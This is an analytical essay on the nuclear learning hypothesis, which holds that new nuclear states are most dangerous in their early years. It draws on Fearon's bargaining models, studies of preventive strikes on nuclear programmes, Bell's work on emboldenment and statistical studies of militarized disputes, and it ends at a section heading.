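# Nuclear learning and the dangerous early years of new nuclear states

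## The claim, and what it means for a state to learn

Nuclear learning is a change in beliefs about nuclear weapons, or in practices based on those beliefs, that results from experience or from observing others. The nuclear learning hypothesis is that new nuclear states (states in roughly their first decade with usable nuclear weapons) are more dangerous at first and become cautious through experience. Political scientists began writing about nuclear learning during the Cold War. Joseph Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, used the idea to explain changes in how the two superpowers handled their arsenals. After India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, others, including Khan and Jacobs (2014) in *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia*, used it to study how the two new nuclear states were faring.

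Researchers can also test the hypothesis statistically with datasets of militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, asked whether the length of time a state has had nuclear weapons affects its conduct in such disputes. He found that acquiring the weapons makes a state more likely to answer a military challenge in kind, and makes its opponents more likely to answer its own challenges, but that the effect reverses over time.

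Horowitz measured how long states had had nuclear weapons, but time alone does not explain why a state becomes more careful. The usual explanation is that a new nuclear state pushes too hard, comes close to nuclear war in a crisis, is frightened and behaves better afterwards. Two claims in this explanation need separate tests. The first is that states become cautious only after a crisis, and the second is that each new nuclear state must have a crisis of its own.

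The first claim fails if some state became cautious through study, planning or slow routine, without a fright. The second fails if some state became cautious after watching another state's fright. If caution does need a crisis, but one crisis can teach every state, then the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, might have been enough for every later nuclear state. If each state needs its own crisis, every new nuclear state adds a dangerous period and the risks compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a state's first crisis has a one-in-twenty chance of ending in nuclear use. The chance that at least one of ten independent crises ends that way is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

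Most organizations learn from small failures. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, a review of research on how governments draw lessons, mentions a proposal that managers should deliberately accept small losses to learn from them. He adds that this is less feasible for statesmen who face threats to national security. States don't fight small nuclear wars to learn from them, so a crisis that stops short of war may be the nearest substitute for a small failure.

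The second claim may be true of some lessons and false of others. Second-hand learning (learning from another's crisis or accident without having one's own) plainly happens elsewhere in foreign policy, which seems to weaken the claim. Levy cites J. Steinberg's finding that the memory of Britain's capture of the neutral Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807 influenced German decision making for a century. Latecomers to nuclear weapons also have far more to study than the first nuclear states had. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon, in *Michael Krepon’s Op-ed in Arms Control Wonk on Nuclear Learning*, points to the wealth of public information and to existing models that a latecomer can follow, reject or adapt. But he also thinks that every nuclear state learns partly by doing. Khan and Jacobs give a reason to agree with him. India and Pakistan found out where each other's red lines lay through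 repeated crises, and they could not have learned this from Cold War history.

### The ten nuclear states

Ten states have built nuclear weapons. The count excludes Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, where Soviet weapons remained for a time after 1991. Most analysts think Russia controlled those weapons.

| State | First test | Uncertainty about the starting date |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Small |
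| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1949 | Small |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | Small |
| France | 1960 | Small |
| China | 1964 | Small |
| Israel | No acknowledged test | Large: first weapons probably in the late 1960s |
| India | 1974 | Large: usable weapons came later; further tests in 1998 |
| South Africa | No acknowledged test | Large: first device around 1980; the government later dismantled its weapons |
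| Pakistan | 1998 | Large: probably able to assemble a weapon by the late 1980s |
| North Korea | 2006 | Moderate: date of the first usable weapon unknown |

Conclusions about new nuclear states can depend on which uncertain starting date is used. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) already counted India and Israel as nuclear states. India had set off a nuclear explosion in 1974, and the CIA had told President Johnson of Israeli weapons by 1968. Khan and Jacobs treat both India and Pakistan as having no history in nuclear weapons before 1998, which puts India's start 24 years after its first explosion. For Pakistan, the choice of date affects how to interpret the Kargil War of 1999, a limited war with India in the mountains of Kashmir. The war came one year after Pakistan's tests, but perhaps a decade or more after Pakistan could first have assembled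 a bomb. Anyone who cites Kargil as evidence about new nuclear states has therefore chosen a starting date, even if they don't state it.

Deterrence, in Waltz's definition, means stopping someone from doing something by frightening him. It differs from defence, which discourages an attack by making it hard to carry out; a state that relies purely on deterrence could not stop the blow, but it could punish the attacker afterwards. For that it needs a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate. Waltz requires three things of such a force:

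- some part of it must appear able to survive an attack and strike back;
- its survival must not depend on firing early, in response to what may be a false alarm;
- nobody must be able to set the weapons off by accident or without authority.

He accepts that every nuclear state goes through a period when its forces are crude. He thinks the danger in that period is small because, by the time he wrote, all of them had kept their weapons under control.

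### What counts as learning

Levy's definition of learning has become the usual starting point. He defines it as a change in beliefs "as a result of the observation and interpretation of experience", and Khan and Jacobs use the same phrase in their study. Interpretation is important because people have to work out for themselves what an experience teaches. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and war followed within a year. According to Levy, Truman in Korea, Eden at Suez, Kennedy over Cuba, Johnson in Vietnam and Bush in the Persian Gulf all invoked the lessons of Munich, but it seems unlikely that one lesson fitted all five cases.

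Scholars disagree about whether a wrong lesson counts as learning. The psychologist Philip Tetlock distinguished five usages of the word in studies of foreign policy and found that investigators sometimes use it in incompatible ways. Under one usage, which he calls the efficiency conception, a government has learned only if it matches its means to its ends better than before. Levy prefers a neutral usage that includes wrong lessons. He argues that scholars want to explain why policies change, and that incorrect learning is an important source of change.

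The neutral usage is better here. It allows for states learning the wrong lesson, so the hypothesis has to be that new nuclear states learn caution, not just that they learn. A leader who comes out of his first crisis convinced that the enemy always backs down has learned something, but he is now more dangerous.

Nye distinguishes simple learning, in which a government changes its means but keeps its goal, from complex learning, in which it changes the goal itself. Levy notes that this parallels an older distinction in the study of organizations between "single-loop" and "double-loop" learning. Suppose a government wants to seize a province. If a nuclear scare leads it to use irregular fighters instead of tanks, it has done some simple learning. If it gives up on taking the province because it decides that no territory is worth such a risk, the learning is complex.

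The same decision can count as correct learning by one standard but not by the other. Khan and Jacobs give the example of Pakistan's short-range battlefield nuclear weapons. These might count as correct simple learning if judged as a solution to a tactical problem. They can count as incorrect learning if judged against the larger goal of strategic stability, since they can prolong and intensify the insecurity on both sides. A state also need not learn everything at the same speed. Nye found different degrees of learning in five areas of the US–Soviet nuclear relationship.

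Either sort of learning can make a state cautious, but caution from the simple sort is probably less durable. A government that still wants the province will try again once it finds a method that seems safe.

The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf drew the other distinction, between factual and inferential learning, in a 2012 article and restated it briefly in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018). Factual learning is learning about the blast, fire, radiation and deaths that the weapons cause. Inferential learning is learning what those facts imply for policy. People who agree on the facts can draw very different inferences. Some conclude that the weapons are too dangerous to keep, others that each side should arrange its forces so that neither gains by striking first, and others that having more weapons than the enemy is an advantage. Khan and Jacobs use the same terms but extend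 factual learning to include the numbers, types and capabilities of weapons.

The distinction narrows down what a state might need a crisis to learn. Every government can learn what a nuclear explosion does to a city from the evidence of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If states need experience for anything, they need it to infer how far a rival will go, how well their own officers will keep control, and whether a threat that worked in planning will work on a frightened opponent.

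### Who learns

Khan and Jacobs report that their project on South Asia began by treating learning as simple and observable, and that they soon had to ask who learns. The most straightforward answer is a leader, because leaders have beliefs and can change them. But leaders leave office and take their beliefs with them.

Learning is harder to define for organizations, because an air force does not hold beliefs the way a general does. It has routines, a term Levy uses broadly for rules, procedures, strategies and technologies, along with the culture through which members interpret them. In his account, individuals learn first and then deliberately try to improve the routines; the organization has learned once the new routine is in place. This process can fail at any step. Levy cites Lloyd Etheredge's explanation that the US government failed to learn from the Bay of Pigs, the botched invasion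 of Cuba it sponsored in 1961, because subordinates who told the truth put themselves at risk. Peter Lavoy, a South Asia specialist who spoke at one of the workshops for Khan and Jacobs's project, thought that governments can learn but rarely do. He named two conditions for complex learning: leaders willing to challenge basic assumptions, and an organization that preserves lessons while still rewarding people who question them.

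A state, then, learns when a lesson outlives the people who drew it. Even this may not make it safe, because deterrence involves at least two parties. Knopf argues that stability depends on leaders in all the relevant states drawing similar inferences. Khan and Jacobs judge that India and Pakistan had not managed this ten years after their tests. The two governments did not agree on each other's nuclear capabilities or on how a conflict would escalate. India believed that it could fight a limited conventional war without crossing Pakistan's nuclear thresholds, a belief that is risky when only one side holds it. Caution on one side can even make matters worse if the other side discovers that it can now push harder.

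The claim that each new nuclear state must have its own crisis assumes that the state is what learns. If leaders learn but don't pass on their lessons, each generation of leaders would need its own crisis. If pairs of rivals learn together, each new rivalry would need one, and an established nuclear state facing a new nuclear neighbour would be something of a beginner again.

### Changes that look like learning

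A state can become more cautious without learning anything. The clearest example is a change of leader. If a reckless president loses power to one who was always careful, policy improves even though nobody has changed their mind. A historian who says a state has learned has to show that the same people came to think differently, or that new people adopted a lesson from their predecessors.

A changed balance of power can have the same effect. Suppose a state stops threatening its neighbour while the neighbour builds a second-strike force. The state may have stopped because threats had become too dangerous, and it might resume them if the neighbour's force decayed.

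The subtlest case is an unchanged calculation applied to new facts. Imagine a general staff that will recommend an invasion only if it puts the chance of nuclear retaliation below 20 percent. It starts with an estimate of 10 percent, so it recommends the invasion. Then the enemy disperses its missiles into the countryside. The staff thinks this move 60 percent likely from an enemy that means to retaliate and 20 percent likely from one that is bluffing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new estimate:

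(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.25

The staff now advises against invading. Its behaviour has become more cautious, but its views about nuclear weapons and how much risk is tolerable have not changed. Levy sees a conceptual problem in calling this learning, because the revision follows directly from events and the thinking of the people involved has no independent effect. He considers it closer to adjustment to circumstances. The distinction is a fine one, though, since the staff did change its estimate of its enemy.

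Historians can sometimes separate these explanations. In *Political learning by doing*, Stein (1994) examines the change in Soviet foreign policy under Mikhail Gorbachev after 1985. A younger generation had come to power and the distribution of capabilities had shifted, but she judges that neither explains the direction and scope of what Gorbachev did. She concludes that he arrived at a new understanding of Soviet security by trial and error, after failures.

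Learning is harder to identify in statistics, because other things change as a nuclear state ages. Its first leaders depart, its arsenal usually becomes harder to destroy, and its government gathers information about its rivals. Any of these changes could help produce the pattern over time that Horowitz found, so the pattern one would expect if new nuclear states learn might also appear if they do not.

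### Between Waltz and Sagan

The learning hypothesis falls between the two positions in the best-known debate about the spread of nuclear weapons. In their book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz argues that "more may be better" and Scott Sagan that "more will be worse". Waltz holds that the weapons make states cautious more or less at once, because anyone can see how much damage a few warheads would do, and he expects new nuclear states to be more mindful of danger than some of the old ones were. Sagan, a political scientist who studies accidents and military organizations, expects more nuclear states to mean more chances for disaster through accident, miscalculation or the biases of the organizations in charge. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of the debate in The National Interest, traces his objection to Waltz's assumption that states are under very strong pressure to behave rationally.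 Sagan holds that experience alone does not reliably make a military organization safe. The learning hypothesis agrees with Sagan about the early years and with Waltz about the later ones. Knopf, who shares Sagan's worries about proliferation, argues against Waltz that no leader is born knowing what nuclear weapons do or which actions are too risky, so caution cannot be a property of the weapons themselves. Waltz does allow for some learning, since one of his reasons for wanting the weapons to spread slowly is that states need time to learn to live with them. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a blog post on the debate, observes that Sagan needs to be right only once, while Waltz needs to be right every time. Anyone who relies on states to learn from their first crisis faces much of the same difficulty as Waltz, because the crisis has to end without nuclear war before the lesson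 is of any use.

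## Why a new arsenal raises the danger at first

According to the nuclear learning hypothesis, the danger is greatest in a new nuclear state's early years, but inexperience is only part of the reason. A rival may attack before the arsenal is ready. The new owner may take risks it would otherwise have avoided. Its first weapons may be so few and exposed that its leaders feel they must fire early or let officers in the field decide when to fire. Neither side yet knows what the other will tolerate. Experience can teach them this, but making a small, exposed arsenal safer from attack requires more missiles or better-hidden ones. The early years could therefore be the most dangerous even if states learn nothing.

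### A rival's incentive to attack first

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It is somewhat puzzling because war harms both sides, and both could do better with a deal. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that the deal fails because the rising state cannot make a binding promise not to exploit its future strength. Even if the promise is sincere, nobody can enforce it once the state is strong.

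A model with two periods, simpler than Fearon's own, captures the logic. A stronger state and its rival divide something worth 1 today and 1 again later. If they fight, the winner keeps everything from then on. The stronger state wins a war today with probability p and a later war with probability q. War costs it c, and it values a later gain at a fraction d of a present one. If it attacks today, it can expect

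p(1 + d) − c

If it waits, its rival can offer it everything today, which is worth 1. Later the rival will concede only enough to make war not worth fighting, which is q − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + d(q − c)

The stronger state attacks if attacking is worth more to it than waiting. In the table, p and d are both 0.9, and the loss from a war today is 0.1.

| What the rival's weapons change | Attack now | Wait | Result |
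|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning later falls to 0.3 | 1.61 | 1.18 | War |
| Chance of winning later stays at 0.8 | 1.61 | 1.63 | No war |
| Chance stays at 0.8, but a later war costs 0.5 | 1.61 | 1.27 | War |

If war costs 0.1 in both periods, the tipping point is a later chance of about 0.78. The last row is probably closest to the effect of nuclear weapons. A superpower could still defeat a small nuclear state, but the risk of losing a city can by itself make waiting unattractive.

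In the model, raising the cost of war does little to prevent the attack if the cost is the same now and later. A state that dreads war today will dread it later too, and its rival can then push it harder. Doubling the cost to 0.2 in both periods, with the state's later chance of winning at 0.3, lowers the value of attacking to 1.51 and the value of waiting to 1.09, so the state still attacks. In Fearon's version, which has infinitely many periods, the declining state attacks if d·p₂ − p₁ > C(1 − d)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, and C is the declining state's cost of war. When d is 0.9, C is multiplied by only 0.01. In his account, the declining state attacks because it expects a poor bargain in peacetime, even if it does not fear that its rival will ever attack.

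The model assumes that both governments know p and q exactly, though real governments have to guess. It also treats an attack as decisive, when a real air raid may only delay a weapons programme. No outsider condemns the attacker or helps the victim. The rival cannot limit its own strength, though Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to do so if that avoids an attack. He also doubts that the preventive motive causes many wars by itself. He thinks that in 1914 fear of Russia's growing army made German leaders more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

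### Attacks made and attacks considered

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) tested the preventive motive statistically, using a dataset of all the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do so if they had already fought the other state, if that state was highly autocratic, and if the two had divergent foreign policy interests. Fuhrmann and Kreps report a coefficient of 2.845 for earlier violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.006, and researchers who reran their data and code in 2020 got the same result. The estimate is nearly three standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the coefficient alone does not give the probability of an attack.

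In the 2009 discussion paper that preceded the article, Fuhrmann and Kreps also reported that neither the prospect of retaliation nor that of international condemnation seems to deter attackers. States accept serious consequences if the threat looks serious enough. This fits the model, in which the cost of war matters little.

Individual cases fit less neatly. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a survey written in about 2012, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Many took place during wars already under way, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in Norway and Iraq's bombing of an Iranian power station in the 1980s. Israel's raids on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 are the best-known exceptions. But Fuhrmann also lists governments that considered a strike and held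 back, often because they feared the consequences. In the 1980s India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a plan to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then cancelled it at the last minute, partly for fear of condemnation. In 1994 American officials were prepared to risk a war over North Korea's programme, but a diplomatic bargain ended the crisis for a time. Both findings may be right, because fear of the consequences may stop a government from striking without stopping it from planning to.

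These attacks have so far killed few people. According to Fuhrmann, the 1981 raid on Iraq killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. He warns against taking much comfort from this, since an Indian strike on Kahuta could well have started a war.

Sobek, Foster and Robison (2012), in *Conventional Wisdom?*, compared how often states were the targets of militarized conflicts between 1945 and 2001, depending on how close they were to having nuclear weapons. The closer a state came to acquiring them, the more likely it was to be attacked, especially over territory. After acquisition the risk fell sharply, but not below that of states that had never tried to get the bomb. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, similarly found that states with nuclear weapons programmes were more prone to international crises between 1945 and 2000.

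Threatened states are the most likely to want a bomb, so some of the danger may have caused the programme rather than resulted from it. That would explain why the risk is high throughout the programme, and perhaps why it rises, if threatened governments hurry. It explains the sudden drop in risk after acquisition less well. The pattern Sobek and colleagues found fits the preventive motive better.

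The timing of the danger fits the learning hypothesis rather badly. The danger peaks before the state has a weapon, so before it can have learned anything from owning one. The danger then drops after acquisition itself, and the rival has to show restraint rather than the new nuclear state.

Acquiring nuclear weapons doesn't always end the danger of attack, however. Fuhrmann reports that the Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities during their 1969 border crisis, five years after China's first test. The American Prospect (1994) published the record of a National Security Council meeting on 20 July 1961, twelve years after the first Soviet test, at which top military and intelligence officials briefed President Kennedy on plans for a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. Some senior air force and CIA officials apparently believed that the American lead in missiles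 might allow a successful first strike in late 1963. Rivals are tempted to attack a force they think they can destroy, and a force can look that vulnerable for years after the first test.

### China in 1964, Iran in 2025

In the early 1960s President Kennedy and his advisers considered attacking China before it tested a nuclear bomb, either by bombing or through covert paramilitary operations, according to the National Security Archive (2001), a research group that publishes declassified documents. His aides and CIA officials discussed preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reproduces a journal entry by Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, about a White House meeting of 21 June 1963 on the test ban negotiations. The entry's passage on an "accidental drop" is missing from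 the government's published record. Historians disagree about how seriously Kennedy himself took these ideas.

Robert Johnson of the State Department's Policy Planning Council gave the main argument against an attack. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his conclusion that a Chinese bomb "need impose no new military restrictions" on the American response to aggression in Asia. He thought even intercontinental missiles would leave the basic imbalance between the two countries in place. He expected China to continue the kind of border probes and revolutionary wars that the United States already faced. In the model's terms, Johnson was saying that q would stay high and that a later war would be little more damaging than an early one.

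Johnson then examined the possible attacks in an April 1964 paper. An official summary, *Destruction of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, lists four methods, beginning with an overt conventional bombing attack, which would have had to be relatively heavy. In a covering note to the White House, *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, Rostow (1964) described Johnson's paper as the broad consensus of a group that included officials from the State Department, the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs and the CIA.

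On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers tentatively decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, but remained willing to explore joint action with the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. China tested its bomb the following month. The case shows how much can depend on an estimate like Robert Johnson's, though it doesn't prove that his was decisive, because American officials also worried about the military consequences of a strike. Nobody in Washington had ever dealt with a small, hostile nuclear state, so those who feared the Chinese bomb and those who discounted it were both guessing.

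Israel, and then the United States, bombed nuclear sites in Iran in June 2025, when Iran had no nuclear weapons. The case fits most of the pattern Fuhrmann had described more than a decade earlier, because Iran was an authoritarian state with a long record of hostility toward its attackers. But Fuhrmann thought a dispersed programme would make a strike less attractive, and Iran had sites at Natanz, Qom, Isfahan, Arak and elsewhere, while Iraq and Syria had each had one main facility to destroy. He also expected the attackers to worry about retaliation, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Neither obstacle prevented the attack. One case can't settle the matter, but this one supports the finding that a sufficiently alarmed government will accept serious consequences.

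### Bolder owners

Nuclear weapons can embolden a state because its opponent fears escalation. Suppose a state sends irregular fighters across a disputed border. Before the state had nuclear weapons, its neighbour might have responded by invading. Now an invasion could end in a nuclear strike, so the neighbour may choose a milder response. The new nuclear state expects this and tries what it once thought too dangerous. This can lead to a crisis if the neighbour responds harshly anyway.

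The nuclear threat does not have to be entirely believable to work. Bell (2021) explains in *Nuclear Reactions*, drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, that the mere chance of a crisis getting out of control makes every escalation against a nuclear state riskier. Bell also gives a bureaucratic reason for the early danger, which is that people who have spent years arguing for the bomb want to show that it was worth having. In Pakistan, the army controlled the nuclear programme and also planned the Kargil War, assuming that the weapons would inhibit India's response.

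Governments have found it hard to predict whether nuclear weapons will embolden a state. Bell describes a 1963 American intelligence estimate of how the bomb would change China. Analysts wrote in one paragraph that major changes in Chinese foreign policy were unlikely, and in the next that they expected China to feel much stronger and become more assertive. A senior intelligence official added a footnote calling the two statements "somewhat inconsistent".

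Both paragraphs could be right if they are about different kinds of behaviour. In *Beyond Emboldenment*, Bell (2015) objects on roughly these grounds to using a single word for everything a state might do differently once it has the bomb. He separates six kinds of behaviour, which he defines with examples in his later book.

| Behaviour | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | Pursuing existing aims more belligerently | South Africa in Angola from the late 1970s |
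| Expansion | Taking on wider aims, new allies or new adversaries | American alliances after 1945 |
| Independence | Acting without an ally's support or against its wishes | Britain toward the United States |
| Bolstering | Strengthening an ally or friend | Britain toward its junior allies |
| Steadfastness | Backing down less and defending the status quo more firmly | Britain when others challenged its position |
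| Compromise | Accepting less in an existing dispute | To some extent, the United States at the end of the Second World War |

These behaviours carry very different risks. Aggression can start a war directly, steadfastness is dangerous mainly if somebody issues a challenge, and compromise should make war less likely. Bell finds that Britain became more steadfast, more independent and more supportive of its allies after it acquired nuclear weapons, but not more aggressive, expansionist or accommodating. A simple yes or no to whether the bomb emboldened Britain would therefore be misleading, since "yes" would group Britain with Pakistan and "no" would miss real changes.

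The categories are hard to distinguish in practice. In a published reply, *The Effects of Acquiring Nuclear Weapons*, Michael Cohen argues that Bell's own evidence shows Britain authorizing aggression, at least with limited aims and over the short term. In the 1956 Suez crisis, for example, Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after it nationalized the Suez Canal. Historians can call Britain's part in this steadfastness, because it was defending a position it already held, or aggression, because it sent an army to do so. The dispute weakens Bell's boundaries between categories more than his main point, since Britain still looks unlike Pakistan even in Cohen's version.

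In the book, Bell also predicts how different states will use nuclear weapons. States at war or under serious territorial threat use them to act aggressively toward the enemy and stand firm against it. More secure states use them to become less dependent on a stronger ally, if they have one. Beyond that, rising states expand, while declining ones strengthen their existing allies. Bell tests the theory on Britain, South Africa and the United States and concedes that it does not fit perfectly. Three cases can't establish a general rule, but the theory is a serious rival to the learning hypothesis. On Bell's account, states use nuclear weapons for aims they already had. A threatened state would then remain aggressive while the threat lasted, whatever its leaders had experienced, and become less aggressive when its circumstances improved.

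How long emboldenment should last also depends on what causes it. Bell and Miller, in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, find more low-level conflict, though not more war, between states when only one of them has nuclear weapons. They attribute this to nuclear states widening their interests, rather than to the weapons protecting them from retaliation by stronger opponents. Emboldenment that comes from wider interests should last longer, because the state would have less to unlearn than one that had misjudged its protection and discovered the error in its first bad crisis.

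### Small forces and early firing

A first arsenal usually consists of a few weapons at a few sites, so a rival may hope to destroy them all in one attack. The new state's leaders know this. If warned of incoming missiles, they must either wait and risk losing everything or fire and risk starting a war over a false alarm. They may also fear being killed before they can give any order. They could let field commanders fire on their own authority, but then a single frightened or mistaken officer could start a nuclear war. The rival also knows about these risks and may decide to strike before the other side panics.

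In Fearon's model, when striking first brings an advantage, peace can hold without an outside enforcer only if that advantage is smaller than the two sides' combined costs of war. The advantage is f − s, where f is a state's chance of winning if it attacks first and s is its chance if the other side does. If f is 0.7, s is 0.3 and each side's cost is 0.15, the advantage of 0.4 exceeds the combined cost of 0.3, and at least one side will always want to attack. If both sides hide their forces well enough to bring f down to 0.55 and s up to 0.45, the advantage shrinks to 0.1 and peace can hold. Powell (2006) shows that the same basic mechanism drives preventive war, in which the advantage lies in attacking now rather than later.

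Nuclear war would do more harm than almost anything two states could quarrel over would justify, so in theory the condition for peace nearly always holds. Fearon himself doubts that the extreme case explains real wars. European leaders in 1914 overestimated the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks that such an advantage makes war more likely by leaving less room for agreement, so that a few threatening moves are enough to commit both sides to war. In a crisis, leaders who believe that war is coming whatever they do no longer treat the damage it would cause as a reason to wait, and compare only f with s.

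Schelling thought that each side's fear of the other's fear might push both toward a surprise attack that neither wanted. Powell, in earlier work that Fearon cites, argued that rational adversaries would not fall into this spiral. His argument is less reassuring for a state with poor radar, untested communications and ten minutes to decide.

This danger fades as the arsenal grows. Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each weapon, independently of the others. The probability that at least one weapon survives is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵) with five weapons and 99.5 percent with fifty. Assuming independence is optimistic, since one bomb can destroy several weapons at the same base, but dispersing the weapons makes the assumption more realistic. The danger shrinks in this way as long as the state keeps building weapons, even if its leaders' thinking doesn't change. But a bigger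 arsenal also means more weapons to guard against accidents and theft, and experience helps more with those risks.

### Limits that nobody has tested

Neither a new nuclear state nor its rival knows what the other will fight over, and neither has much reason to believe what the other says about it. Fearon explains that if announcing a firm limit made the other side demand less, every government would announce one whether it meant it or not, so the announcement would carry no information. To be believed, a state may therefore have to do something dangerous that a bluffing government would not want to do, such as a mobilization that creates a real risk of war.

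The same problem applies to military strength. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders felt almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his country a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not convince the Russians that it was stronger than they thought, because they would not have believed a boast and the details would have given away its plan. Fearon adds that a rising state may seek a fight to prove its new strength. A new nuclear state has similar trouble convincing others. A test proves that it has a bomb, but not that the bomb would survive an attack or that its leaders would dare to use it.

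So the two sides test each other's limits. Suppose a state thinks its rival will go to war if it loses more than a certain share of a disputed territory, and that this limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 20 and 80 percent. Seizing 30 percent carries a one-in-six chance of war. If the rival does not go to war, the state learns that the limit is above 30 percent. Seizing 40 percent then carries a one-in-five chance of war.

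The state in this example has learned something true from a probe that succeeded quietly, and the lesson makes it bolder just as the risk of the next step rises. To learn caution, it needs a response alarming enough to reveal the limit but not so violent that it starts the war. This is probably the best argument that caution requires a crisis, and it suggests that each pair of rivals may need a crisis of its own.

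### What arsenal growth cannot cure

Two of these dangers can shrink without anyone learning from a crisis. A rival loses its reason for a preventive attack once it can no longer destroy the arsenal, and leaders lose their reason to fire early once they know that some of their weapons would survive an attack. Learning can speed this up, even without a crisis. A rival may discover that it can live beside a hostile nuclear state, as Washington did with China, and a new nuclear state may copy an older one's methods of hiding missiles.

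A larger arsenal doesn't reveal a rival's limits, and it may embolden a state further. If both sides are sure that no one can win a nuclear war, each may feel freer to fight a small conventional one. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, tested it with a new dataset of nuclear capabilities and found that several measures of a more stable nuclear balance are associated with a substantially higher probability of conventional conflict. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, find that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict. Neither result rules out learning, since a state may turn to proxies because a crisis has taught it to avoid direct war, but that would be simple learning, which leaves the state's goal unchanged.

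The order of events can help separate the effects of learning from those of a growing arsenal. Learning is the better explanation if a government becomes careful soon after a frightening crisis, while its missiles are still few and exposed. If it stays reckless through the crisis and becomes careful only when it has missiles on submarines, the submarines are probably the reason.

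## What the record of disputes shows

Historians can check the order of events in one country at a time. Political scientists who use statistics compare many countries over many years, hoping that each country's peculiarities will average out. They have found some evidence that new nuclear states behave differently from old ones, but much less evidence that learning is the reason.

### How the studies work

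Many of these studies begin with a list of every pair of states in every year. To study who starts disputes, researchers list each pair twice a year, once with each state as the possible challenger. *A Double-Edged Sword* (Sanaei 2021) begins with 1,187,735 such entries for the years after the Second World War and records whether each possible challenger started a militarized dispute with the other state. It then estimates how the chance of a dispute varies with the two states' relative power, forms of government, years at peace with each other and nuclear weapons.

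Other studies begin with the disputes themselves. The outcome is then whether the target answered a threat or use of force with one of its own, which political scientists call reciprocation. Horowitz studied this outcome, with years of possession as the explanatory variable. A stripped-down model of the same general type, simpler than a published one would be, looks like this:

P(target answers) = F(a + bN + cNT + other factors)

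N is 1 if the target has nuclear weapons and 0 if it doesn't, T is the number of years it has had them, and F turns any number into a probability. If b is positive, a brand-new nuclear state answers more often than a similar state without the bomb. If c is negative, that difference shrinks every year and disappears when T reaches −b/c. With invented values of 0.6 for b and −0.03 for c, it disappears after 20 years, and after that the nuclear state answers less often than the state without the bomb.

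A state's rate of reciprocation can mislead because it depends on which challenges the state receives. Suppose a state always answers eight in ten challenges over territory and two in ten over fishing rights. In its first nuclear decade, it faces ten of each and answers half of them. Its neighbours then grow wary of the bomb and stop challenging it over territory. Its rate of answering falls to 20 percent, so it looks more cautious even though its policy has not changed. Sanaei thinks that earlier studies largely ignored this problem. His correction uses shared land borders and assumes that a border affects whether a dispute starts but not whether the target answers. The correction made a statistically significant difference in his data, so the problem seems to be real.

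### What Horowitz's result means

Horowitz found two effects that reverse with time, but only the effect on how often a nuclear state answers challenges concerns that state's own caution. Older nuclear states let more challenges pass, roughly as the learning hypothesis predicts. In *Proliferation & Instability*, an undergraduate thesis that reviews this literature, Sagerstrom (2019) interprets the result as a learning curve, with states adjusting when they enter showdowns and how often they concede.

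The other effect is that opponents resist a new nuclear state's challenges at first but resist less later. They may have learned to take the weapons seriously, or the arsenal may have become more frightening. Either way, the weaker resistance could tempt the nuclear state to make more threats, so the finding is poor evidence of growing caution, at least on that state's part.

Answering a challenge is also not always reckless. A state that stands its ground when a neighbour moves troops to the border is steadfast in Bell's sense, not aggressive. Both of Horowitz's outcomes describe what happens after a dispute has started, so they don't measure how often new nuclear states start disputes. A count of disputes also gives a brief show of force the same weight as the Cuban missile crisis. Crises like the Cuban one matter far more to someone worried about nuclear war, but there are too few of them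 for this kind of statistical analysis.

### Whether possession matters at all

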